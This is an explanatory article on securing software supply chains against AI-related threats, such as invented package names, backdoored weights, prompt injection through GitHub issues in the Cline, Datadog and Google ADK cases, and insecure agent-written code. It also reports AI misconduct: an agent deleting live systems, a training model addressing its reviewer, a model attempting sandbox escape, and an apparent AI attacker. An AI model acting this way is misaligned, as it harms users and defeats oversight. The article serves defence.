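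Waiting to install a new release works only if someone else finds the problem first. Concerned users sent PyPI 13 reports about LiteLLM. FutureSearch sent the first, according to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). If everyone waited three days, fewer users could notice a problem, and discovery would depend more on researchers who scan new releases. A three-day wait also does little against malware that stays inactive for a month.

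### Package names that models invent

Attackers can also publish a package long before anyone installs it, in which case its age gives no protection. Coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In an attack known as *slopsquatting*, an attacker collects these invented names, registers one on a public registry with malware attached, and waits for a developer or coding agent to install it. The risk is greater with agents because, as *PackMonitor* (2026) points out, the attacker's code may run in the agent's own environment.

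Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the packages they recommended against the live Python and JavaScript registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package references pointed to packages that didn't exist at the time. The questions came from an earlier test by Spracklen and colleagues, in which commercial models of 2024 averaged 5.2% and open ones 21.7%. The gap between the two groups has closed, at least for the one open-weight model in the newer test, but the best rate has barely changed in two years.

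All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker could reach users of several suppliers by registering one of these names. Registration is free, and Churilov estimates that collecting names on this scale costs about $1,160 in model fees.

So far attackers seem to have made little use of the opportunity. Within about six months, people had registered packages under 25 of the 2,282 invented names. One of those packages contained malware, though Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others. If every invented name were equally likely to appear, roughly one answer in 3,400 would contain a name that someone registered in that period. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had belonged to malicious packages, which the registries had already removed. The test covered single answers without any lookup, and an agent that searches the registry first may make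 fewer mistakes.

The rate also depends heavily on the request. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own machine. The models invented names in up to 10% of routine requests, but in 40–73% of requests written to provoke this error. Someone who can influence an agent's instructions may therefore be able to make the error much more likely.

Checking that a package exists stops the agent from trying to install most invented names, but it fails when an attacker has registered the name. Raj and Sahu add a classifier that judges the package from its name and registry details. They also handle a common source of confusion, packages whose names differ from the names used in code. For example, code that imports `cv2` needs the package `opencv-python`, and a developer or agent that tries to install `cv2` will get whatever someone has registered under that name.

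Checks on the file itself do little to stop this attack. The hash will match, a signature will correctly identify the attacker's account, and a package registered months ago will pass the waiting period. An internal mirror that holds only approved packages does stop the attack. When the agent requests an unknown name, the installation fails and a person can decide whether the package is real and necessary. Each review takes some time, but a mature application doesn't need a new package every day.

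### Model files and the code around them

A language model consists of weights and the code that uses them. According to Microsoft (2026), an attacker can tamper with a model in two ways, by hiding ordinary malware in its files or by training harmful behaviour into its weights. The usual software checks work reasonably well against malware, and a safe file format removes one common way for malware to run.

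For years, many developers shared models in formats based on *pickle*, Python's built-in method for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call arbitrary functions. Loading a model can therefore be enough to run an attacker's program. Hugging Face created the safetensors format to remove this risk, according to its *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). A safetensors file has a short header describing the data, followed by the raw numbers. PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains that the format has no executable content.

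The shop should accept its email-sorting model only in a format like this. If a model is available only as a pickle file, someone can convert it on an isolated machine that holds no credentials, then check that the converted model gives the same outputs.

The format protects only the weights file. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository on Hugging Face that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model for removing personal details from text. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added a file, `loader.py`, that downloaded and ran password-stealing malware on Windows computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the instructions told users to copy the repository and run a script. Hugging Face has since disabled access to the repository.

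Checking the publisher would have been the most direct protection against that script, because the repository belonged to an account called Open-OSS, not OpenAI. Admitting only the weights and necessary settings to the internal mirror, and reviewing any script as code, would also have worked. A safe weights format would not have protected anyone who ran the script, and a hash would only have confirmed that the user had an exact copy of the malicious repository. A scanner might have missed the malware, because the loader fetched it from elsewhere.

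A three-day wait would probably have worked too, though the reports don't give the exact time from publication to removal. Popularity is a poor substitute for these checks. The repository collected 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, and HiddenLayer thought the attackers had almost certainly inflated both numbers.

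### Hosted models and tools that change after approval

A team that uses a model on a supplier's servers never receives the weights, so it cannot check them against a hash. The model's name can also be unreliable. Churilov requested DeepSeek's V3.2 model through the general name `deepseek-chat`, but data returned with responses during the same period listed a different model, `deepseek-v4-flash`. An application can therefore start using a new model without any change by the team, and the team's earlier tests may no longer apply.

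Where a supplier offers a dated model name, such as OpenAI's `gpt-5.4-mini-2026-03-17`, the shop should request that name, log the identifier returned with each response, and repeat its tests when the identifier changes. Because this relies on the supplier to report model changes accurately, the shop could also send the same 200 test messages every night. If the assistant normally handles 95% of them correctly, the number of correct answers would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3, so a drop from 190 to 180 would be hard to attribute to chance. This test can detect a general change in behaviour, but not one that appears only after a rare phrase.

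The courier's tracking tool presents a similar problem. The tool's server uses the Model Context Protocol to send the shop's agent software a list of functions and their descriptions. These descriptions become part of the model's prompt, so someone who changes them after approval can insert a prompt injection. The shop can hash the approved list and refuse to connect if the list changes. However, the courier, or an attacker who takes over its server, can change what a function does without changing its description, so the shop also needs to limit what it accepts back. If the shop's code passes on only a date and a delivery status from a fixed list, instructions hidden in a hostile reply won't reach the model.

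Add-ons that run on the shop's own machines are easier to control. The team can copy the whole folder, including the plain-English instructions, to its mirror, hash the folder and switch off automatic updates. But if the instructions require the agent to fetch further guidance from a web page, the hash doesn't cover that page, and its owner can change it at any time.

### Looking for hidden triggers in the weights

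Suppose the email-sorting model comes in a safe format, its hash matches, and its signature belongs to the publisher the shop expected. The signature shows who published the weights, but not how the model will behave. The model may still have a *backdoor*, harmful behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger, as in the earlier example of poisoned training data.

An attacker may not need access to the original training. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, added such behaviours by editing a small part of the weights in finished models. If someone edits a copy of a well-known model, comparing its hash with the original publisher's will expose the change. This check doesn't help if the attacker publishes the edited model as a new one, because there is no clean original to compare it with.

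Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, tries to recover the trigger from the model's weights. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, so the scanner first prompts the model with the special markers that structure a conversation, which can cause it to reproduce parts of those examples. It then extracts suspicious phrases and tests each one for signs of a trigger. One sign is that the model's attention is concentrated on the phrase and largely absent from the rest of the prompt. Another is that its normally varied output becomes almost fixed. Approximate versions of a trigger often work too, which makes the search easier.

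Microsoft reports that the scanner was effective, with few false alarms, on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). It works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. Microsoft acknowledges that open-ended behaviour is harder to detect, including writing insecure code, which is one of the outcomes software teams most need to catch.

Other backdoors may leak too few examples for testers to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was a topic, Harry Potter, instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to the backdoor. At that rate, a tester would need around 1,500 texts for a 95% chance of seeing one example, and would still have to recognise it. Comparing the texts using a second model did make the relevant one stand out. The experiment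 tested free generation as a way to find triggers, not Microsoft's complete scanner.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with roughly 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender has the weights and knows what harmful behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Three methods that search for a trigger by gradually adjusting the input never found the planted trigger. Instead, they found general-purpose *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that bypass a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

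A simpler method did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 candidate words or word fragments into about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the harmful behaviour followed. But they had included the real trigger among the candidates and inserted each one in the position used during training. A real defender could test every candidate individually with about 3.6 million prompts. If the trigger were two words from the same list, the defender would have to test 576 million ordered pairs, using about 86 billion prompts.

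Reading the weights directly avoids these trials. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors without running the models. Both model types were small by current standards, and an attacker who knew about the method could defeat it by keeping the backdoor out of the scanned layers and filling those layers with other changes. The method then failed on all 16 models. In the eight where those changes were random noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

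These results are consistent with the broader findings of TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2019 to detect hidden triggers. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that analysing weights works best on small models and becomes much less effective on large ones. Methods that work backwards to find a trigger arguably did best in TrojAI's tests, but large language models remain an unsolved problem. Removal is also unsolved, because even after finding a trigger, a defender can't be sure that further training has eliminated the behaviour.

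Scanning a model from an unfamiliar publisher is still worthwhile, because a positive result is a good reason to reject it. But a model shouldn't get extra permissions just because a scan finds nothing. The shop can limit its free model to choosing one of five labels for each email, with no tools, internet connection or access to the order database. Ordinary code should reject any other output. If the model does have a hidden trigger, the attacker can then misdirect an email, which is much less serious than issuing a refund or copying the customer records.

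## Controlling changes to code when models write it

Checks on third-party components don't cover code written by an organization's own coding agent. Even an agent that nobody has tampered with can leave a security hole in a new feature, and a compromised one can add a hole on purpose. A code control policy addresses both risks by setting conditions that every change must meet before it is merged into the application.

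### Rules that the server enforces

The shop keeps its code in a repository on a hosting service such as GitHub. The live application comes from one copy of the code, the main *branch*. Developers and agents work on other branches and then open a *pull request*, a proposal to merge their changes into the main branch. The hosting service can block the merge until certain conditions are met. Because the service checks these conditions itself, an agent can't simply ignore them as it could an instruction in its prompt.

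The shop's policy has six rules:

- Nobody writes directly to the main branch, administrators included (*branch protection*).
- Every agent has its own account, which can open pull requests but can't approve them, merge them or edit the policy.
- A person other than the author approves each change, and whoever gave an agent its task counts as an author.
- An approval lapses if the code changes afterwards.
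- Sensitive files have named owners, who must approve any change to them.
- The required tests and scans pass on the exact version that will merge.

The third rule is needed when agents have their own accounts. If an agent works under a developer's account, the hosting service treats the developer as the author and requires someone else's approval. If the agent has its own account, the service treats that developer as an independent reviewer, who could then approve work that nobody else has seen. If the service doesn't record who started a task, the shop needs to add a small check that compares that person's name with the approver's. Approval by a second agent wouldn't solve this, because the two agents aren't independent.

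It is still worth giving each agent its own account, for the same reason as using separate payment keys. If the shop learns in June that since April one agent has been following instructions hidden in bug reports, it can suspend that agent's account and list every change the agent proposed.

### Files that change behaviour without looking like code

The same rules should cover everything that alters what the application or its agents do. Teams often keep prompts and model names in a supplier's web console, where anyone with a login can edit them without review. The shop moves them into the repository. A reviewer can't judge a new model version from the one line that names it, so the policy also requires running the shop's 200 test messages against the new version and showing the reviewer the results.

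The owner of a component's tool permissions is the person responsible for its damage estimate, who updates the estimate before approving a higher limit.

At the start of each task, many coding agents read an *instruction file*, a plain-text list of the team's conventions and commands. A harmful line in this file can affect every later change, so the file needs an owner even though it looks like documentation.

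*Infrastructure definitions* are files that a tool such as Terraform uses to create, alter and delete servers and databases. A short edit to one of these files can remove a live database. At the course platform DataTalks.Club, a coding agent deleted live systems through Terraform. Reviewers should therefore see both the edited text and the tool's plan, which lists what it would create or delete. Ordinary code can check the plan and block any database deletion until the owner agrees. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, automatically reviews infrastructure changes before they merge, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

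The list of code owners, the required tests and the files that define the pipeline, which has its own credentials, also need owners. Otherwise an agent could remove a check in one pull request and, in the next, make a change that the check would have blocked.

### One change through the gates

A developer asks the coding agent to let customers download an invoice for any past order. The agent writes a page that takes an order number from the web address, finds the order and returns the invoice as a PDF. The first version of the page has several faults, and the gates stop most of them.

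| Gate | What it stops in this change | What it can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| Branch protection | The agent's attempt to write straight to the main branch | The content of the change |
| Secret scan | A storage key that the agent typed into the code | Any flaw that isn't a visible secret |
| Static analysis | A database query that includes text from the web address unchecked | Which customer may see which order |
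| Functional tests | A crash when an order has no invoice | Requests that nobody wrote a test for |
| File ownership | An edit to the agent's own permission file, allowing internet access | The files without owners |
| Second person's approval | A wrong total on partly refunded orders | Whatever the reviewer overlooks |

*Static analysis* examines code without running it, for example by tracing whether text from a stranger can reach a database command. The shop also has to replace the storage key, because the repository keeps earlier versions of the code and anyone with access can still read the key in them.

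A missing permission check in code written by an agent can pass tests, static analysis and human review. Suppose an agent adds an invoice page to a shop's website. The page checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the order belongs to that visitor, so any customer can change the number in the web address and download someone else's invoice. The tests pass because each one requests an invoice as the right customer. Static analysis finds nothing because its general rules don't cover who owns an order. The reviewer might notice the fault, but the new page looks just like the shop's older order-tracking page, which the agent copied from and which has the same fault.

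The shop can close this gap with a test that logs in as one customer and requests another's invoice, order and address. Once that test is a required check with a named owner, the agent can't weaken it to make its own code pass. But someone has to think of the test first, and until then the invoice page's security depends entirely on whether the person approving the code notices the problem.

### Less time for each review

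*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a business software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, pull requests opened per developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably doesn't account for the whole rise. The paper's more cautious estimate, which compares developers within the same month, attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI.

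If each reviewer's share of changes had grown by the same factor of 2.09 while their hours stayed fixed, the time per change would have fallen to about 48% of its earlier level. For example, a reviewer with five hours a week and 15 changes to read has 20 minutes for each, but would have only 9.6 minutes with 2.09 times as many. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the time per line would fall further, from about 34 seconds to 9.

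The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and its reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total had tripled, the number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of pull requests that received a review with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The number of these pull requests still grew by a factor of around 1.7, close to the growth in reviewers, and the median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. People apparently kept doing about as much careful review as before. They approved the extra pull requests without comment, or a machine handled them.

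Quality held up by coarse measures. The share of pull requests that merged declined gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that were *reverts*, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems fair, because developers would have had to undo more of the new code if a large share of it had visibly broken the product.

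The revert rate is a very weak measure of security. Developers revert a change when they notice a problem, and the shop's invoice page works for every honest customer. Nobody would revert it until a customer or an attacker tried a different order number, perhaps years later. Even then, the shop would probably add the missing check instead of removing the page. A constant rate also allows more total harm, because three times as many changes with the same proportion of holes means three times as many holes. He and colleagues note other limits, including that developers may have used AI for safer changes and that the measures miss defects and incidents.

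At one company with unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories, pull requests with the company's AI label took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, after allowing for author, month and size. Reviewers there didn't simply approve AI code without scrutiny. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared averages and found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's, which may be because developers gave some agents simpler tasks. Neither result shows how well anyone understood the code.

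One way to check whether people understand the code they approve is to question them about it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. They propose that independent auditors select a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. A failure halts any release that depends on the work. If a quarter of all such work would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one case. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The scheme was designed for AI laboratories, but the shop could run a small version by choosing two merged changes a week and asking whoever approved each one what could go wrong with it.

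### How often model-written code is insecure

Less careful review matters because agents often write insecure code. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave 81 short programming requests to each of seven AI tools and examined the 567 resulting Python programs. They found 995 flaws, 98% of them high or critical in severity. Depending on the tool, 73% to 90% of the programs had at least one flaw.

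These numbers don't describe ordinary code in late 2026, because the models were old, such as Claude 3 and GPT-4o, and the requests came from a collection designed to provoke particular flaws. About 260 of the 995 flaws also came from a single setting, a web framework's debugging mode left on, which can let a stranger run code on the server. A one-line rule in the pipeline would catch those.

Newer agents do better on simple mistakes but still fail often where security depends on something the request left out. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) started from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each one, they removed the code around the flaw and gave an agent a description of what the missing code should do, without mentioning security. They did this at three sizes, from a single function to a large part of the repository. Hidden tests then checked whether the program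 worked with the agent's code and ran an attack against it.

Five of the six agents produced working code on about 90% of the 450 tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the attack on 25.1%, and the weakest did so on 16.4%. An agent can test its work thoroughly and still miss a security flaw. In one task, Kimi K3 wrote 33 tests for a feature that imports files, and fixed a bug they exposed. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read uploaded files with a default setting that let them create arbitrary objects inside the program.

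Every task in the benchmark came from a place where a vulnerability had already occurred, and the selection favoured difficult tasks, so the results don't show that three quarters of all agent-written code is insecure. The original code would, by construction, have failed every security test, so the benchmark gives no reason to think that agents are worse than the developers they replace. Some of the researchers work for the Qwen team, whose model was tested on the benchmark and was used to help prepare it, although it ranked in the middle.

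The differences between types of flaw are more useful to a team than the total. Agents avoided memory errors in 34% of attempts and access-control flaws, such as the one in the shop's invoice page, in 18%. They withheld data that a response shouldn't reveal in only 0.7%. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents include safeguards that are part of writing good code, such as checking an input's length, but omit those that depend on a policy that they can't learn from the code.

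Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's result from 24.7% to 46.2% and had almost no effect on how often the code worked. DeepSeek V4 Pro barely improved, and results for flaws that reveal data stayed near the bottom for every model. A general reminder is worth including. Stating the specific policy, such as "customers may download only their own invoices", would presumably help more, though the experiment didn't test that.

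Coding agents also copy vulnerabilities from surrounding code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested this with 20 pairs of tasks built from real C and C++ projects. The tasks in each pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the repository was secure. When that code was insecure, the share of secure results fell by an average of 35.4 percentage points across five models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. In a second experiment, with web applications that didn't depend on neighbouring ones, the average gap was only 7.8 points, so the effect seems strongest when the agent has to study existing code to do its task.

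A warning against copying bugs reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Telling an agent to follow the existing structure and style increased the effect, and for GLM 5.3 it doubled the harm from insecure neighbouring code, from 4.5 to 9 percentage points. Many teams would put such a line in an agent's instruction file without considering the risk, which is a good reason to give that file an owner who knows about security. Secure neighbouring code improved the results, so the shop should repair its order-tracking page before it asks for more pages like it.

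It is unclear whether newer models are closing the gap between working and secure code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) describes evidence that the gap narrowed over successive versions of two commercial model families, but not of Llama, Meta's open models.

### What static analysis and AI reviewers find

Static analysis is fast and gives the same answer each time, and an agent can't change its findings by arguing. But it finds only flaws that someone has written a rule for. Morkonda and colleagues used CodeQL, GitHub's analysis tool, to look for 12 types of flaw. It reported no cases of six types, including missing logins, unsafe file uploads and badly protected passwords, and it had no rules for three of the six. When they used GPT-4o to look for those six types, it reported 436 flaws, or 44% of the study's total.

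This suggests that a model can find flaws that static analysis misses, but not how many. The code contained no deliberately planted flaws, so there is no way to measure how many each detector missed, and some of GPT-4o's reports may be false alarms. GPT-4o was also one of the seven tools whose code it examined. It reported 60 flaws in its own programs and an average of about 63 per tool for the other six, so it showed no obvious bias towards its own code. But these counts wouldn't reveal a type of flaw that GPT-4o can't recognise, because it would miss that type in every tool's code.

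There is little research on AI code reviewers in real companies. *LLMs in DevSecOps* (Chitraju and Pritom, 2026) covers 21 studies of language models in software security. Only three of them concerned code review, and they mostly used open-source or other non-production code.

The best argument for AI reviewers is that they can look at every change, which people at the company studied by He and colleagues had stopped doing. Models can also recognise flaws in code they have just written. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked to look for flaws, models evidently use knowledge that they don't use when asked to write a feature.

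The author and reviewer may share blind spots, which would make a second opinion less useful than it seems. Asking the same model twice wouldn't reduce the missed 30% to 9%, because it would probably overlook the same flaws again. A different model should do better, and the results of Wu and colleagues give some idea of how much. Claude Fable 5 wrote working, secure code for 113 of the 450 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol for 111. Both succeeded on 62 tasks, compared with the 28 or so expected if their successes were unrelated. Sol succeeded on 49 of the 337 tasks that Fable 5 failed, or about 15%, compared with 25% of tasks overall.

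At least one of the six models succeeded on 44% of the tasks. If the models had succeeded independently at the same individual rates, that figure would have been about 76%. Some of the overlap must come from tasks that are hard for anyone, and these results are for writing code, not reviewing it. Still, they support the objection more than the idea that several models together will catch nearly everything. A reviewer from a different supplier is worth having, but only as a partly independent check.

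An AI reviewer also reads the comments in the code, which can mislead it. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove the behavior. A compromised agent could deliberately write a comment claiming that the security team had already approved leaving out a check. The shop could run its AI reviewer a second time on a copy of the change with the comments removed, although names and other text in the code can still mislead it.

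These tools don't necessarily save people time, either. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after open-source projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests, or about 25% more comments in total.

False alarms could make this worse. The 69.9% figure covers only vulnerable code, so it doesn't show how often a reviewer flags sound code. Suppose that five of the shop's 100 weekly changes have a security flaw, and that the AI reviewer finds 70% of them but also flags 20% of the other 95. It would raise 3.5 correct warnings and 19 false ones, and a busy developer who sees that about five out of six warnings are wrong will soon start dismissing them.

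On this evidence, the shop should let an AI reviewer block a change but not approve one. Its warnings are useful even if it misses a lot, but its approval could replace review by the only person who might know that invoices are private. To give human reviewers enough time, the shop can decide in advance which kinds of changes don't need their review. If 11 of the 31 changes each reviewer now gets every week affect only page text or colours, the tests and scans can check those, and the other 20 can get 15 minutes each instead of 9.6. Ordinary code should identify the exempt changes from the list of changed files, since the agent's description of its work could be wrong.

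### Anthropic's freeze and the code already merged

All these gates check only new changes, so they don't catch problems in code that merged earlier, under weaker rules or while reviewers were falling behind. Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026 with its *training environments*, simulated tasks with automatic scoring that it uses to train its models. Its teams were producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide on each one that the automated checks flagged. Some environments let a model earn a high score by cheating. Several misconfigurations in the surrounding software had also caused some training runs to use the model's private reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its thinking.

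In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It wrote a specification that every environment had to meet, rebuilt the review process, and asked environment owners to use the pause to test and repair their work. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems including cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Repaired environments had to pass the new review before returning to training.

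The freeze gave the reviewers time to catch up, which a stricter rule for new changes alone wouldn't have done. But a month without changes is a long time in that industry, and it is hard to say how much harm the freeze prevented. Anthropic suspects that its quality control averted worse incidents, and it trained a model on 80 defective environments to see the effect. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems more than any of the company's normal models did. This result supports quality control in general, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the April freeze, and the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July still occurred.

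A software team can recertify on a much smaller scale. If it has 40 prompts, permission lists and instruction files, and each takes half an hour to check, one person can check them all in 20 hours, with changes frozen during the review. At Anthropic's rate, about four would need repair. Rereading all the application's code would take far too long, so the team should start with the files that have owners, then check any code that agents merged before the current rules applied.

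Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than necessary. It has since started tightening the conditions for dismissing a flag. The shop's 19 false warnings a week create the same risk, and requiring a person to look at each flag doesn't remove it. The shop can treat each dismissal as a change that needs a written reason and a second person's approval, and recheck a random sample of dismissals later. If one in ten dismissals were wrong, a sample of 22 would have a 90% chance of including at least one wrong dismissal.

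## Building and releasing when agents run in the pipeline

After a change is merged, the pipeline releases it using credentials that few employees have. The shop's pipeline can replace the live website's code, and a software publisher's pipeline can send an update to every customer. An attacker who steals those credentials can release code that nobody has reviewed, as the LiteLLM attackers did.

Many teams now run agents in the same pipelines to sort bug reports, review proposed code or repair failed tests. A pipeline's *workflow files* define what it runs and when. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 GitHub search that found about 34,000 workflow files referring to agents from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Some of these agents start automatically when a stranger posts a bug report, and the stranger's text becomes part of the prompt.

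### How a stranger's text reaches the credentials

A pipeline that runs only written scripts can handle a stranger's bug report fairly safely if the scripts treat the report as data to store or display. An agent may instead follow the report as an instruction. *Demystifying Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can do harm. The agent may use its own tools, for example to run a command. Even if it has no dangerous tools, a later script may act on its output without checking it, so removing the tools solves only part of the problem.

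Wang and colleagues wrote a program that traces strangers' text through workflow files and ran it on 13,392 workflows that use AI. They confirmed 496 exploitable flaws, so at most 3.7% of the workflows had a confirmed flaw. The count can include mild flaws, such as letting a stranger influence the label on a bug report, and it leaves out any that the program missed. They also looked at 1,033 ready-made pipeline steps listed as AI-assisted and found that only 21 offered a setting to control who may start them. Of the 1,033 steps, 160 were agents, so at least 139 agents lacked the setting.

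A stranger can also supply the agent's instruction file. When a pipeline agent reviews a proposed change, it usually works on a copy of the code that already includes the change, and the agent software loads any instruction file there as guidance from the owner. Requiring an owner to approve edits to that file doesn't help, because the agent reads the file before anyone has approved it. Isbarov and colleagues tried eleven attacks, some of this kind, on five workflows that use agents from four suppliers. Each supplier's agent was open to at least one serious attack. The researchers had changed the trigger of Google's workflow so that outsiders' changes could reach its secrets, so that result is less typical.

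They ran the attacks in real, temporary repositories. When they ran the same attacks in three simulated environments, the best simulator predicted only 4 of the 14 that worked on the live system, and the other two predicted none. One reason was that the standard step for downloading code leaves the job's access token in a settings file, which the simulated machines didn't have. A team that wants to know whether its agent is safe should therefore test it in a disposable copy of the real pipeline.

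### The attacks on Cline and Datadog

On 21 December 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, added an agent that responded to new *issues*, the bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can post. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of what went wrong, Rizwan (2026) explains that anyone could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands, so a stranger could get it to run code by writing instructions in the issue's title.

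The agent's GitHub token could only read the code and write to issues, but its workflow shared a *cache*, a store of files that speeds up later builds, with the workflow that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker could plant altered files in the cache, and the nightly workflow would run them with access to the publishing credentials. The security researcher adnanthekhan, who found the flaw, points out in *Clinejection* that these credentials could publish the ordinary version of Cline as well as the nightly one.

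He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February, after several attempts to reach Cline. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the JavaScript package registry. On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on users' machines. The version was available for about eight hours and had roughly 4,000 downloads, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

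That title implies that the intruder got in through the issue agent, which is likely but unproven. adnanthekhan demonstrated the hijacking only in his own copy of the repository. He found signs that someone had tampered with Cline's real cache between 31 January and 3 February, but couldn't tell how they got in.

Ten days after the Cline release, an attacker using the account name hackerbot-claw, apparently itself an AI agent, targeted two public repositories of the monitoring company Datadog. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) reports that in one, the attacker opened two issues containing prompt injections aimed at an agent that assigns issues to teams. Both injections failed, and that agent's output described them as attempts at manipulation. The attacker succeeded in the other repository without prompt injection. A workflow there copied the names of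 changed files into a shell script, and the attacker proposed a file whose name contained a command.

The intruder could add a new branch to that repository, but Datadog's rules blocked changes to the main branch and releases. The workflow also held no important secrets. By StepSecurity's count, the attacker ran code in at least four of the campaign's seven targets and gained more access in one popular repository by stealing a token with write permission.

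Datadog concluded that its issue agent wasn't vulnerable to prompt injection, but two failed attempts are weak evidence of that. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker who gets 100 attempts at its Opus 4.6 model has a 21.7% chance of at least one success. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who gets two would have only about a 0.5% chance. The limits on the damage are more reassuring, because a successful injection would still not have exposed sensitive secrets or let the attacker put code into the repository.

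### Separating the job that reads from the job that writes

A pipeline runs its work in *jobs*, each with its own machine and its own permissions. Suppose the shop wants an agent to label the bug reports that its support assistant files from customers' complaints. The labels are payment, delivery, account, website and other. The safe arrangement has four steps:

1. Ordinary code saves the text of the report to a file.
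2. A *reading job* starts on a clean machine and gives the agent that file. The job has no stored credentials and can't change the repository.
3. Ordinary code checks that the agent's answer is exactly one of the five labels, and stops the run if it isn't.
4. A *writing job*, which has no model and runs on a different machine, adds the label to the report.

If a complaint hijacks the agent, the most harm the agent can do to the repository is to mislabel one report, as long as the pipeline takes the report's number from its own record of what started the run. If the agent supplied the number, it could relabel any report in the system.

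The fixed format also limits how much a hijacked agent can leak in each run. A choice among five labels carries at most log₂ 5 (about 2.3) bits of information, so leaking a 128-bit key would take at least 56 runs, whereas a free-text comment could leak the whole key in one.

Hamsen and colleagues publish a sample workflow with a similar check, but it runs everything in one job, whose token can edit pull requests. The sample also uses the standard download step, which Isbarov and colleagues found leaves the token in a settings file. Only the agent software's own limits on the agent's tools stop it from reading that file. Separate jobs would keep the write token out of the agent's reach even if those limits failed.

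Some agents have to produce more than a label. One that repairs the shop's failed tests, for example, outputs a set of edits. The job with write access can still refuse edits to workflow or instruction files, limit how many files change, and open a pull request that needs the usual approval.

The shop should also check what the writing job's posts can trigger. In the repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, a public agent analysed new issues and posted comments through a bot account. A second agent, which could edit code, ran whenever a trusted collaborator posted a certain command, and the bot counted as a trusted collaborator. The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026) reports that Pillar Security used an issue to make the public agent post the command, then extracted the bot's access token from the second agent's job. This was a demonstration,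 and there is no evidence of a real attack.

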